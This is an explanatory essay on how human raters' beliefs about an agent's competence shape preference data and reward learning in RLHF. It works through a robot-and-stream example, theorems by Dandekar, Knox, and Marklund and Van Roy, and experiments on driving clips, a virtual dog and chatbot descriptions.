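Even a badly wrong belief about a model does harm only when it changes the rater's choice. Dandekar and colleagues have a theory of when that happens and how much worse the trained agent can perform as a result. The theory is set in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in steps and collects rewards along the way, so a robot illustrates it better than a chatbot does. It is supported by mathematics and a simulation. Testing whether real raters behave as it predicts requires experiments on people, such as the same researchers' study of driving clips.

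### Value and advantage

A robot is walking along a path beside a stream. It can stay on the path or step onto a stone in the middle of the water, and neither choice earns any points. From the stone, it has to jump to the far bank. It gains 1 point if it lands and loses 1 point if it falls in.

The value of a position, V^π(s), is the total reward to expect from position s onwards if the agent follows policy π. The value of the stone therefore depends on which robot is standing on it. If the robot lands its jump with probability q, then

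V(stone) = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

The stone is worth 1 to a robot that never misses, 0.8 to one that lands nine jumps in ten, and −0.4 to one that lands three in ten.

Advantage compares a single action with what the agent would normally do in the same position:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. A perfect robot would always choose the stone, so for that robot stepping onto the stone has an advantage of 0 and staying on the path has an advantage of −1. For a robot that lands three jumps in ten and normally stays on the path, stepping onto the stone has an advantage of −0.4.

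### Three formulas for one comparison

Suppose a rater watches two clips that start from the same spot. In one, the robot stays on the path. In the other, it steps onto the stone, and the clip ends before the jump. Three formulas for the rater's choice share the same outer form:

P(stone preferred) = σ(k × (score of stone clip − score of path clip))

The number k, called the inverse temperature, determines how closely choices follow the scores. At 0 the rater picks at random, and at very high values the rater always picks the clip with the higher score. In this example k is 5.

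The formulas differ in how they score a clip. The usual one, partial return, adds up the rewards the agent collects during the clip. Neither clip contains any rewards, so under this formula the rater should be indifferent.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip, and a car escapes a crash with only a scrape in the other. Only the scraped car has been penalised so far, so partial return is higher for the car that is about to crash. Knox and his co-authors proposed scoring clips by regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. In practice, this means adding up each action's advantage under the best possible policy and preferring the clip with the higher total.

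In Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based preference model, the rater still scores each action by its advantage, but under the policy the rater imagines the agent will follow.

| Formula | What the rater expects after the clip | Score gap, stone minus path | Chance of preferring the stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Not considered | 0 | 0.50 |
| Regret | The robot always lands | 1 | 0.993 |
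| Belief-based, q = 0.9 | The robot usually lands | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Belief-based, q = 0.3 | The robot usually falls in | −0.4 | 0.12 |

The table omits the value of the starting position because both clips start in the same place, so that value cancels out when they are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* notes the same cancellation in the regret formula.

The regret formula is the special case of the belief-based formula in which the rater imagines a perfect agent. A rater who gives the robot even odds has a score gap of 0 and so chooses exactly like someone who ignores the future, which means one comparison isn't enough to distinguish the two raters.

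MacGlashan and colleagues had already modelled human feedback as an advantage under the agent's current policy, which is why praise fades once the agent has learned an action. Dandekar and colleagues instead use the policy the rater believes the agent follows, and that belief can be wrong.

### Do people look beyond the clip?

Knox and colleagues tested the first two formulas on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each square of road. They practised driving the van, then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

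They measured each formula by its average loss, the same −log P that a reward model minimises in training. Random guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These losses correspond to typically giving the participant's actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret described people better, though neither formula predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in visible reward, participants also tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

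This is good evidence that people look ahead, but it doesn't show much about which future they imagine, because the researchers didn't vary how well participants expected the van to drive. Both the regret formula and the belief-based one would have fitted the choices of someone who assumed a competent driver.

Theory also gives a reason to want raters to look ahead. Knox and colleagues describe a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing subtracts 10 points and declining scores 0. The gamble is worth taking if winning adds 11 points but not if it adds 9. A rater who judges only outcomes will rank the win first, declining second and the loss third in both cases, so if raters make no random errors, their comparisons contain no information about whether to gamble. Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based comparisons always identify the best behaviour, given unlimited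 data covering every pair of clips.

### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose training makes the robot do whatever the rater usually prefers. A rater who believes the robot lands 90% of its jumps will send it onto the stone. If it really lands 30%, it will average −0.4 points instead of the 0 it would get on the path, so the overestimate loses 0.4 points. A rater who believes it lands 30% when it really lands 90% will keep it on the path, where it will get 0 instead of averaging 0.8, so the underestimate loses 0.8 points.

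The underestimate is worse here only because of the stakes. If falling in means losing 4 points instead of 1, the stone is worth 5q − 4, and the overestimate is worse.

| Cost of falling in | Rater believes 90%, robot really lands 30% | Rater believes 30%, robot really lands 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Loses 0.4 | Loses 0.8 |
| 4 points | Loses 2.5 | Loses 0.5 |

The size of a rater's error matters less than whether it crosses the break-even point, which is 50% when falling in loses 1 point. If the robot really lands 55% of its jumps, a rater who believes it lands 95% is wrong by 40 percentage points but still makes the right choice, which is to jump. A rater who believes it lands 45% is wrong by only 10 percentage points but keeps the robot on the path, which lowers the expected score by 0.1 points. Small errors like this one do little harm because they can change the choice only when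 the two options are almost equally good.

The choices of raters with different beliefs can also cancel out. If half believe 90% and half believe 30%, the group as a whole will choose the stone 55% of the time. Standard training would treat that as a near tie, with a score gap of about 0.04, although every rater sees a clear difference. An expert looking only at the labels could easily conclude that the choice hardly matters.

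A belief can also make feedback redundant by shrinking the differences that the rater is supposed to report. Suppose a rater compares two opening steps of a long proof, one sound and one slightly muddled, and a completed proof is worth 1 point. A rater who thinks the model is brilliant might give it a 99% chance of finishing from the sound step and 98% from the muddled one. With k still at 5, this rater prefers the sound step only 51% of the time. A rater who thinks the model is hopeless, and puts the chances at 2% and 1%, also prefers the sound step 51% of the time. A rater who thinks the model is middling, and puts the chances at 70% and 30%, prefers it 88% of the time.

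*Rewarding Progress* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about automatic feedback on steps of reasoning. It scores each step by its advantage under a second policy, called a prover. In the theoretical analysis, a prover helps only if it gives sufficiently different scores to the steps the model takes. A weak prover can improve a stronger model. The same arithmetic applies to raters. If a rater imagines an agent that always succeeds or always fails, that agent can't help the rater tell good steps from bad ones.

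### When there is nothing left to imagine

The rater's belief matters in the stream example because the clip stops before the jump. If actions have predictable results, the advantages along a clip add up to

rewards in the clip + V(end) − V(start)

The intermediate values cancel. When both clips start in the same place, V(start) cancels too. If both also run until nothing more can happen, V(end) is 0 and only the rewards remain. Knox and colleagues pointed out that regret and partial return then make identical predictions. The same algebra works for any policy a rater might imagine, so the belief-based formula must also make the same predictions. If the clip continues until the robot lands on the far bank, a rater who thinks the robot usually falls in will still prefer that clip with probability 0.993.

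This limits how far the theory applies to language models. Comparing two finished answers to a single question is close to the case where beliefs about the model's competence don't affect the preference, because both answers start from the same prompt and no further action follows. If the rater knows how good each answer is and judges only that, those beliefs have no effect.

A rater's belief about the model's competence also affects their preference when the work is unfinished, as with a few lines of reasoning, the first reply in a long conversation or an agent halfway through a task. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge partial reasoning by imagining how it will continue. In their illustration, an evaluator prefers a segment on the best path if they expect it to continue well, but may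 prefer a different segment if they expect the first to go wrong.

Suppose one partial solution uses a clever substitution and another uses a slow, routine method that would succeed 60% of the time. A rater who thinks the model has a 90% chance of completing the clever solution prefers it with probability 0.82. If a second rater reads the same lines but puts the model's chance at 40%, the probability of preferring the clever solution is 0.27. Kim and colleagues tested a training algorithm rather than raters' beliefs, so their results don't show how often such reversals happen.

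A rater may also use the model's reputation to judge a finished answer that they can't check. The formula doesn't quite describe this, because the rater is unsure about the reward already collected, not about what the agent will do next.

The rater may instead be judging the model's habit of citing rulings from memory. A rater who knows that the three rulings in the tenant's answer are real might still mark it down, because a model that learns this habit will invent some rulings later. This fits the belief-based formula if citing from memory is treated as the risky step and naming a real ruling as its success. But the rater must then disregard the fact that the step succeeded this time. Applying the theory to ordinary comparisons of finished answers therefore requires the extra assumption that raters think about what the model will learn from their choice.

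### When training undoes the error

Even a belief that changes the rater's choices may not change the trained agent. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proved a theorem that sharply limits the harm from wrong beliefs about an agent's policy. Take the advantages under any policy b, good or bad, and use them as rewards. Then for every policy π,

(value of π under the true rewards) − (value of π under those advantages) = V^b(s)

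The right-hand side depends on b and the starting position, but not on π. Replacing the true rewards with advantages therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the same policy remains the best.

The stream example shows how this works. Imagine a rater who expects the robot to stay on the path, and to land only 30% of its jumps if it ever reaches the stone. This rater gives the step onto the stone a score of −0.4. But the rater also expects −0.4 from the stone onwards, so a landing comes as a pleasant surprise and scores 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. A fall scores −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6. For a robot that really lands 90% of its jumps, the expected total is

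−0.4 + 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × (−0.6) = 0.8

That is the true value of stepping onto the stone. Because the rater was too pessimistic about the first step, they give the second step extra credit.

The correction works only if training adds up the scores over the whole task. A greedy robot, which picks the highest-scoring action in each position, compares −0.4 with 0, stays on the path and never collects the credit. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, recommend acting greedily when raters judge by the best possible policy, because the highest-scoring action in each position is then the right one. It is also simpler than planning ahead. But if the policy the rater imagines falls short of the best, a greedy robot repeats the rater's mistake.

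When a rater underestimates a robot, there is a limit to how badly the robot can end up doing. By a standard theorem of reinforcement learning, acting greedily on a policy's advantages gives a policy at least as good as the original. The greedy robot on the path earns 0, better than the −0.4 the rater expected from the stone. But the theorem assumes that the agent can carry out the actions it chooses. An overestimated robot may be unable to perform the jump that made the stone look attractive, so it can end up worse off than if it had stayed where it was.

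This difference between planning and acting greedily matters for language models. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual fine-tuning methods, including those behind ChatGPT, treat each reply as a complete task, even in a conversation with many turns. The model learns to write the reply that scores best now, without counting the scores of later replies.

Suppose the tenant doesn't mention which country they live in. The model could ask, or it could give general advice at once. A rater who thinks the model will mishandle the tenant's reply may prefer the general advice. If the model would have used the reply well, its later responses would earn high scores, but training on each response separately gives the earlier question no credit for them. Developers can't always solve this by adding up the scores afterwards, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores,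 and scores for different turns may not be on a common scale.

A second condition of Marklund and Van Roy's theorem is that the rater can be wrong about the agent's policy but not about how the world works. In one of their examples, a rater wants a robot to reach treasure and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right. A robot that learns from this rater's advantages may keep walking into the left-hand wall.

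A belief about competence can be a belief about the robot's policy or about the world. If the robot falls in because it chooses a bad jump, the mistake is part of its policy, but if it always chooses the right jump and its motor sometimes fails, the failure is part of the world. In the motor case, choosing to jump has an advantage of 0, because the robot has no better option on the stone and the full regret calculation removes luck. A successful landing therefore earns no extra credit to correct the −0.4 for the first step.

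### Separating the belief from the goal

Marklund and Van Roy also propose a different formula, the bootstrapped return, which scores a clip as

rewards in the clip + the rater's estimate of the value of its final position

For the two clips by the stream, this gives the same probabilities as the belief-based formula, but training uses the answers differently. The learning algorithm estimates the rewards and the rater's values separately, then keeps only the rewards. It can attribute a dislike of the stone to the rater's doubts about the next jump, provided that other comparisons show how much the rater cares about landing and falling.

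Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two assumptions, the recovered rewards express the rater's goals even if the rater's beliefs are wrong. The first is that a reward function can represent those goals. The second is that the rater judges clips using consistent beliefs about the future, which can include beliefs about the agent's policy as well as how the world works. The second assumption would fail if a rater thought the model was very capable at the start of a session and incompetent by the end.

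They tested the approach on two simulated raters with the same goal, a corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One rater knew that walls stopped the robot, while the other believed it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same goal from both sets of choices, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the error down to 0.1 on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the raters' expectations about the future influenced their choices more.

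*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this formula to model choices that depend on anticipated as well as realised rewards. Kim and colleagues and *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) condition training on the policy that produced each clip, but that policy may differ from the one the rater imagined.

### The best belief to have

Dandekar and colleagues define a rater's ideal belief about an agent's competence as the one that leads, through the rater's preferences and then training, to the best policy the agent can achieve. They judge a belief by its result rather than its accuracy, though accuracy seems the natural standard if wrong beliefs can do harm.

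Believing that the robot is perfect is not always best. Suppose the robot lands 30% of its jumps today and could never learn to land more than 40%. A rater who believes it is perfect will send it onto the stone, where it loses points on average even after the best possible training. The result is better if the rater believes the robot lands fewer than 50% of its jumps.

The ideal belief does not have to match the agent's current ability either. Suppose practice could raise the robot's success rate from 30% to 70%. A rater who accurately judges today's robot will keep it on the path, so it may never get the practice. A rater who believes the rate is 55%, 70% or 100% will send it onto the stone. All three beliefs are ideal for this choice, although 55% and 100% are inaccurate even for the trained robot.

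This definition is hard to apply in practice because the ideal belief depends on how good the agent can become, which a developer usually finds out only by training it. The definition is more useful as a baseline for measuring how much raters' wrong beliefs distort preference data.

### How much can a wrong belief cost?

Dandekar and colleagues measure the distance from the ideal belief with a quantity called agent-labeler disagreement, or δ. It captures how much value a single decision can lose because the agent has learned from the rater's actual belief instead of the ideal one, taking the worst position the agent could be in. Their theorem, in the version of the work Dandekar and colleagues published in 2026, limits the total loss:

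loss ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, and a reward two steps later counts γ² times as much.

The idea of the proof is to hand over control one decision at a time. Start with the best agent that training could have produced. Let the agent that training really did produce make the first decision, and let the best one make all the others. This costs at most δ. Then let the actual agent make the second decision as well, which costs at most another δ, reduced to γδ because it comes one step later. Continuing in this way gives

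δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the total loss is at most ten times the worst single loss, and at γ = 0.99 it is at most a hundred times. The bound allows for an agent that makes its worst mistake at every step. The robot by the stream makes one wrong decision and then has nothing left to decide, so its loss is far below the bound. A small δ is reassuring, but a large δ doesn't necessarily mean the total loss will be large.

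### Doubts about the bound

The theorem assumes a tabular agent, which stores a separate entry for every position and action, so what it learns by the stream doesn't affect how it behaves on a staircase. But in a language model, a habit such as naming rulings spreads from one question to others. The theorem doesn't account for these spillovers, which can help or harm.

It also assumes that preferences are noiseless, so the rater always picks the clip with the higher score. Real raters sometimes pick the lower-scoring clip, and the formula with k = 5 allows for this. Dandekar and colleagues give a separate bound for noisy preferences in an appendix.

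The last inequality in the proof raises a more serious doubt. By definition, δ measures losses using the values of the ideal belief, but the inequality applies δ to the values of the best trained policy. This seems to assume that the ideal belief and the best trained policy are the same, which they need not be.

A version of the stream example shows why this matters. Suppose the best trained robot would land 70% of its jumps. A rater's belief of 51% is enough to send the robot onto the stone, so it counts as ideal by its result. Another rater believes 49%, and the robot therefore stays on the path. With γ = 0.9, and the jump one step after the decision, the numbers are:

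- Measured by the ideal belief, staying on the path loses 0.9 × (2 × 0.51 − 1) = 0.018. If this is δ, the total loss should be at most 0.018 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.18.
- The best trained robot would have earned 0.9 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 from the stone, so the real loss is 0.36.

The actual loss is twice the supposed maximum. A belief can be accurate enough to produce the right choice but still give a poor estimate of that choice's value.

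Adding a condition can close the gap in cases like this one. A belief of 70% also sends the robot onto the stone, so the best trained policy is itself one of the ideal beliefs. If δ uses that policy's values, δ is 0.36, the limit is 3.6, and the handover argument works. But the theorem would need to include the condition that the ideal belief and the best trained policy coincide, or a proof that they can always be chosen to coincide. Without that, its main lesson is still plausible, but the formula is not guaranteed to hold for every belief that gives the best result.

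### A test in a gridworld

Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. They varied how noisy the agent's behaviour really was and how noisy the simulated raters assumed it to be, then compared the rewards the trained agents earned. If raters should match their beliefs to the agent's competence, each agent should earn the most reward when the assumed noise equals the true noise.

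The researchers conclude that it is often a mistake for raters to assume the agent is perfect, but their table shows that assuming the true noise level is not always better. When the true noise was 0.1, the agent earned 3.11 if raters assumed no noise and only 1.47 if they assumed the correct 0.1.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which compares beliefs with the ideal one and doesn't require the ideal to be accurate. But it counts against the advice that raters should always imagine the agent as it is. When noise is low, the best route for a perfect agent may also be the best for a slightly clumsy one, so assuming perfection does no harm. That explains why the two beliefs might tie, but not why the accurate one did so much worse. Chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap.

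Another possible explanation is that optimism can produce clearer labels. Suppose the robot by the stream lands 60% of its jumps. The stone is then only slightly better, with a value of 0.2. At k = 5, a rater who knows the robot's success rate prefers the stone 73% of the time, while a rater who believes the robot never misses prefers it 99.3% of the time. If training follows the majority of five labels, the accurate rater's labels teach the robot the worse choice in about 12% of cases, and the optimist's almost never do.

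This advantage depends on the optimist being right about which choice is better. If the robot actually lands 40% of its jumps, the accurate rater correctly prefers the path 73% of the time, while the optimist's very consistent labels favor a jump that usually ends in the water.

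## Do human raters' comparisons show the effect?

Simulated raters hold whatever beliefs a researcher gives them. To find out whether people's comparisons also depend on how capable they think an agent is, researchers have to change people's beliefs about the agent while showing everyone the same behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues did this with driving clips, and their experiment is the most directly relevant to preference data. Other researchers changed people's beliefs about a virtual dog or a chatbot, but collected rewards or ratings instead of comparisons.

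### Fifteen pairs of driving clips

Dandekar and colleagues showed one group of participants a video of safe driving, another group a video of unsafe driving, and a control group no video. Everyone then compared the same 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but raters had to choose between speed and caution. For instance, overtaking a lorry saves time if the car can judge the gap but may end in a crash if it can't, so a rater's choice should depend on how well they think the car drives.

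People who had seen the safe video favoured the faster driving more than people who had seen the unsafe one (p = 0.015). The difference was moderate, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the safe video would favour the faster driving more about two times in three.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 and 0.847). We therefore can't tell whether the safe video made people bolder, the unsafe video made them more careful, or both. With 46 people per group, a difference half as large as the one between the two videos would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, so each video may well have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. This matters because ordinary raters most resemble the control group. The study shows that a strong hint about competence can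 change preferences, but not that raters without such a hint start from a wrong belief.

The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed their checks, in groups of 50, 50 and 46. They then randomly dropped four people from each of the two larger groups to make all three the same size, which left 138. If the groups started out about equal, neither video's group lost many more people to the checks than the other's. But losing 44% of participants is still a lot, and the kinds of people who failed may have differed between groups even if the numbers were similar. The random trimming was also unnecessary, because the Kruskal-Wallis test they used to compare the three groups (p = 0.033) works with groups of different sizes. Since that p-value is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, dropping a different eight people might have made the result non-significant.

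The result is also harder to apply to training because Dandekar and colleagues analysed only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This removes guesses, but it can also make a change in confidence look like a change in preference. Suppose someone picks the faster clip in 9 pairs and the more cautious clip in 6, whichever video they watch. A developer who collected all 15 labels would get the same data both times. But if the person feels extremely sure about 4 fast choices and 2 cautious ones after the safe video, their score is 67% fast. If they feel extremely sure about 2 fast choices and 4 cautious ones after the unsafe video, their score falls to 33%.

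The video may also have worked without changing anyone's opinion of the car. Watching a near miss can frighten people, and frightened people may prefer caution from any driver, even a very good one. Dandekar and colleagues reply that they asked participants a free-text question specifically about the car's skills and had GPT-4 score the answers. Those scores can show that people thought about the car's ability, but they can't fully separate the two explanations, because the same video could both lower someone's opinion of the car and frighten them. A cleaner test would show everyone the same dangerous driving and tell half of them that a different car was responsible.

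The researchers also did not train a car on these people's choices. Their theory predicts that a rater's wrong belief can lead to worse driving, but this experiment does not measure how much worse.

### Rewarding a dog for the same step

The influence of a learner's ability is easier to see when people reward the learner directly. MacGlashan and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

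After each step, the trainer responded on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (coded as −50), through doing nothing, to praise and treats (coded as 50). The dog's movements were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds it behaved as badly or as well as its description suggested, and in the third every dog took the alright route. All trainers therefore saw the same first step in the third round, but their average response to it was +9.8 if the dog had been bad in the first two rounds, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

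After equal amounts of training, trainers praised one dog and punished another for the same step, so they seem to have been judging each dog's progress. Tiredness can't explain this difference, though it could explain the earlier finding that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves.

The pattern only partly fits the advantage formula. Under that formula, an alright dog that repeats its usual route should get a score near zero, and a good dog that slips back to the longer route should get a negative one. Trainers punished both, and punished the alright dog more, though the difference was not significant. They may have been comparing the dog with the target as well as with its own past behavior.

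These trainers also had a roughly correct idea of their dog's skill, because the researchers described and demonstrated it. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer without that help has to estimate the learner's policy from its actions. Such a trainer could then praise or punish the wrong things.

Comparisons, however, don't have to swing as much as these rewards did. When someone compares two actions from the same position, the learner's usual result cancels out, as it did for the two clips by the stream. A rater may be delighted by both answers because they think the model is weak, or disappointed by both because they think it is strong, and still choose the same winner. Beliefs about competence can change the label only if they affect the two options differently, as they could in the driving study, where overtaking demands more skill than waiting.

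### The same chatbot under different descriptions

Several experiments are closer to the case of language models, because they varied what people heard about a conversational system. In one of them, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested two rival theories from psychology. According to assimilation theory, people adjust their perceptions towards their expectations, so high expectations raise ratings. According to contrast theory, people notice the gap between expectation and experience, so high expectations lead to disappointment.

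Participants planned a trip to New York, Berlin or Paris with a "bot" that was really a customer-support worker. The worker answered from a fixed database of hotels and flights and did not know how the researchers had described the bot. The researchers told some participants that it was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. The first group expected less of the bot, but after the conversation they rated it as more usable and were more willing to keep using it (4.25 out of 5, against 3.42) and to cooperate with it (4.39 against 3.69).

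In a follow-up with five descriptions, the toddler description again did best, and willingness to use the bot fell as the description grew more impressive. But when Khadpe and colleagues asked new people which bots they would like to try, before any conversation, they clearly preferred the ones with impressive descriptions, so the descriptions that attracted users also made them harder to please.

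Experiments with real language models suggest the opposite. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models and a page that described it correctly, as a better model, or as a worse one. The participants used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Participants with an oversold model rated it higher at the start. Their ratings fell over the session and those of participants with an undersold model rose, but the gap did not close.

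That remaining gap is more impressive than it looks. People with oversold models still gave higher ratings, even though their models were weaker on average than the undersold ones, because the best model in a family can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold. But the quality of the finished work followed the model's real level, not its description.

Morabito and colleagues also report that people's change of opinion correlated with whether the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all with how good their work was. The second result is weak evidence because the work was scored by GPT-5, whose scores correlated only weakly with those of human judges (about 0.30, which was also how well the judges agreed with each other). Scores that noisy would show little correlation with almost anything. The p-values are also uncorrected for the number of tests, and everyone did the tasks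 in the same order, so the larger differences on the acronyms could come from the task or from its place at the end of the session.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, let people choose between a model labelled with five stars for performance and one labelled with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 participants who also saw energy labels, 68 chose the greener three-star model, and they reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who chose the five-star model. But people who choose a greener model over a more powerful one may also rate things differently in general, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the stars.

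Sometimes the way a system is described stops affecting people's ratings once they have used it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did a pointing task with a computer mouse, with or without supposed help from AI. They expected to do better with the help, and many described it as smoother or faster, but their ratings after the task did not differ with and without it.

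| Experiment | What people heard | Before use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | The bot resembles a skilled adult, or a toddler or teenager | Skilled adult expected to be more usable (3.10 against 2.41 out of 5) | Skilled adult rated less usable (3.58 against 4.02) |
| Morabito and colleagues | The model is better, or worse, than it really is | Oversold models seemed more intelligent (5.46 against 4.79 out of 7) | Oversold models still rated higher, by a smaller margin |
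| Klesel and Messer | The model has five stars, or three | Not compared | Five-star users more satisfied (median 6.00 against 5.33) |
| *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* | AI is helping, or is not | Better performance expected with AI | No difference |

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their co-authors (2023) described the same mental health chatbot to people as caring, manipulative or without motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring believed it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did. The people given the caring description also rated its advice as more effective. This well-known experiment is only partly comparable to studies of beliefs about competence, because the descriptions concerned the chatbot's motives, not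 its ability. People who thought it cared also wrote to it more warmly and received warmer replies, so by the end the groups were rating different conversations.

### Do high expectations raise ratings or lower them?

Both results are possible, and a simple formula (an illustration, not one that these researchers fitted) shows how they relate. Let q be the rating an answer deserves and e the rating the person expected to give:

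rating = q + c × (e − q)

A positive c moves the rating towards what the user expected, and a negative c moves it away. If a user expects a 7 out of 7 from a chatbot that deserves a 5, they will rate it 5.6 when c is 0.3 and 4.4 when c is −0.3.

Perhaps c is positive when quality is hard to judge, as with a joke or a persuasive message, and people rely on what they have heard. The travellers could see whether they had their flights and hotel, and a competent adult helper obviously outperforms a toddler. This is a guess, because there are so few experiments and their tasks are so different. A developer who knows only that raters expect a lot from a model cannot yet predict whether they will score it too generously or too harshly.

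For comparisons, the sign of c may matter less than it seems. If a rater has the same expectation of both answers, the difference between their ratings is

(1 − c) × (q_A − q_B)

and e has dropped out. As long as c is below 1, the better answer still wins. A positive c only narrows the gap, which produces more near-ties. The expectation experiments are therefore good evidence about scores that people give to a single system, and weaker evidence about the usual RLHF label, where both answers often come from the same model.

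That protection fails when raters think the two answers come from different models. Morabito and colleagues argue that, for this reason, public leaderboards built on users' votes partly measure what users expect of each model. Hiding the models' names helps only if users can't recognise a model from its style.

### When the answer is already finished

Competence beliefs could distort chatbot training data when raters can't tell how good the answers are. The driving clips stop while the car is still on the road, but a chatbot's answer is usually complete. If raters can see how good both answers are, the belief-based formula predicts no effect. Often they can't, and they can then rely on what they believe about the model.

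Raters' beliefs about a model's competence may affect their comparisons by changing how carefully they check. Suppose answer A names three rulings, one of them invented. A suspicious rater looks up all three and always finds the fake. A trusting rater looks up one, chosen at random, and misses the fake two times in three. Morabito and colleagues' acronym task offers some indirect support. People with oversold models submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording as people with undersold models did (a similarity of 0.32 against 0.17), so the first group seems to have accepted more of what the model gave them. However, choosing a joke is different from checking a fact, and on the job application everyone kept most of the model's draft.

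Beliefs also affect how a rater reads a claim that they can't check at all. Imagine a rater who knows 70% of the real rulings on a subject and comes across one they have never heard of. A real ruling would be unfamiliar 30% of the time, an invented one always. If the rater believes that 95% of the rulings this model names are real, the chance that this one is real is

(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.85

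For a rater who believes only 60% are real, the same calculation gives 0.31. Both raters see the same words and reason correctly from what they believe, but the first will probably reward the ruling as useful detail and the second will probably penalize it as invented. Unlike a general feeling of disappointment, this effect doesn't cancel out when the answers are compared, because only answer A contains the unfamiliar ruling.

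This is the most convincing route for finished answers. It requires only that raters be unsure of the facts, which is common in fields where no automatic check exists. However, the arithmetic follows from probability theory, not from measurements of raters. Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers without subject knowledge put too much trust in fluent explanations, but they did not vary what readers believed about the model.

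Raters may also grade on a curve, as the dog trainers did, and give an answer extra credit for being good for a model they consider weak. Most of this extra credit cancels out when they compare two answers from the same model. It remains when they score each answer separately or grade it against a rubric. A rater who moves from a project with a strong model to one with a weak model could then give the same score to answers of quite different quality.

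The objection is weakest for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose a coding agent has found a bug in a payment system, and a rater has to compare two next moves: patching one line or rewriting the whole module. The rewrite is better if the agent can finish it, but much worse if the agent leaves the module half working, so the rater has to predict whether it will finish. If the developer waits until the agent has finished and then runs tests, the rater no longer has to predict anything. However, long tasks are expensive to run to the end, and tests don't cover everything a customer cares about.

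So the driving study is a better guide to feedback on agents than to feedback on chatbot answers. But a rater may find it much harder to picture how a program will go wrong than how a car will.

### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

A belief can shift a rater's choice more easily if the rater had no firm preference already. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is common in RLHF. They say people often answer without a real opinion and form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available.

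Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with a choice blindness experiment, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly replaces what someone chose. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic preference dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

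Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swapped cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, since real annotation systems don't swap people's answers. It also doesn't mean that the participants had no preferences. In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, so they had kept their reasons even though they said nothing about the swap. Only 21% of explanations drew on the substituted text, and another 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). The page also showed only one answer, with nothing to compare it to. It required a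 written reason, which ordinary labelling usually doesn't, and participants may have written one just because they were paid to.

In the same experiment, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% that coin flips would give. If each label independently matched some shared standard with probability p, two labels would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 56.1% would then correspond to a p of about 0.67, meaning about a third of the labels would go against the standard. Some of that disagreement will be difference of taste, and Wu's participants had no training in the task. To find out how much comes from raters changing their own answers, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same pairs twice, which Wu did not do.

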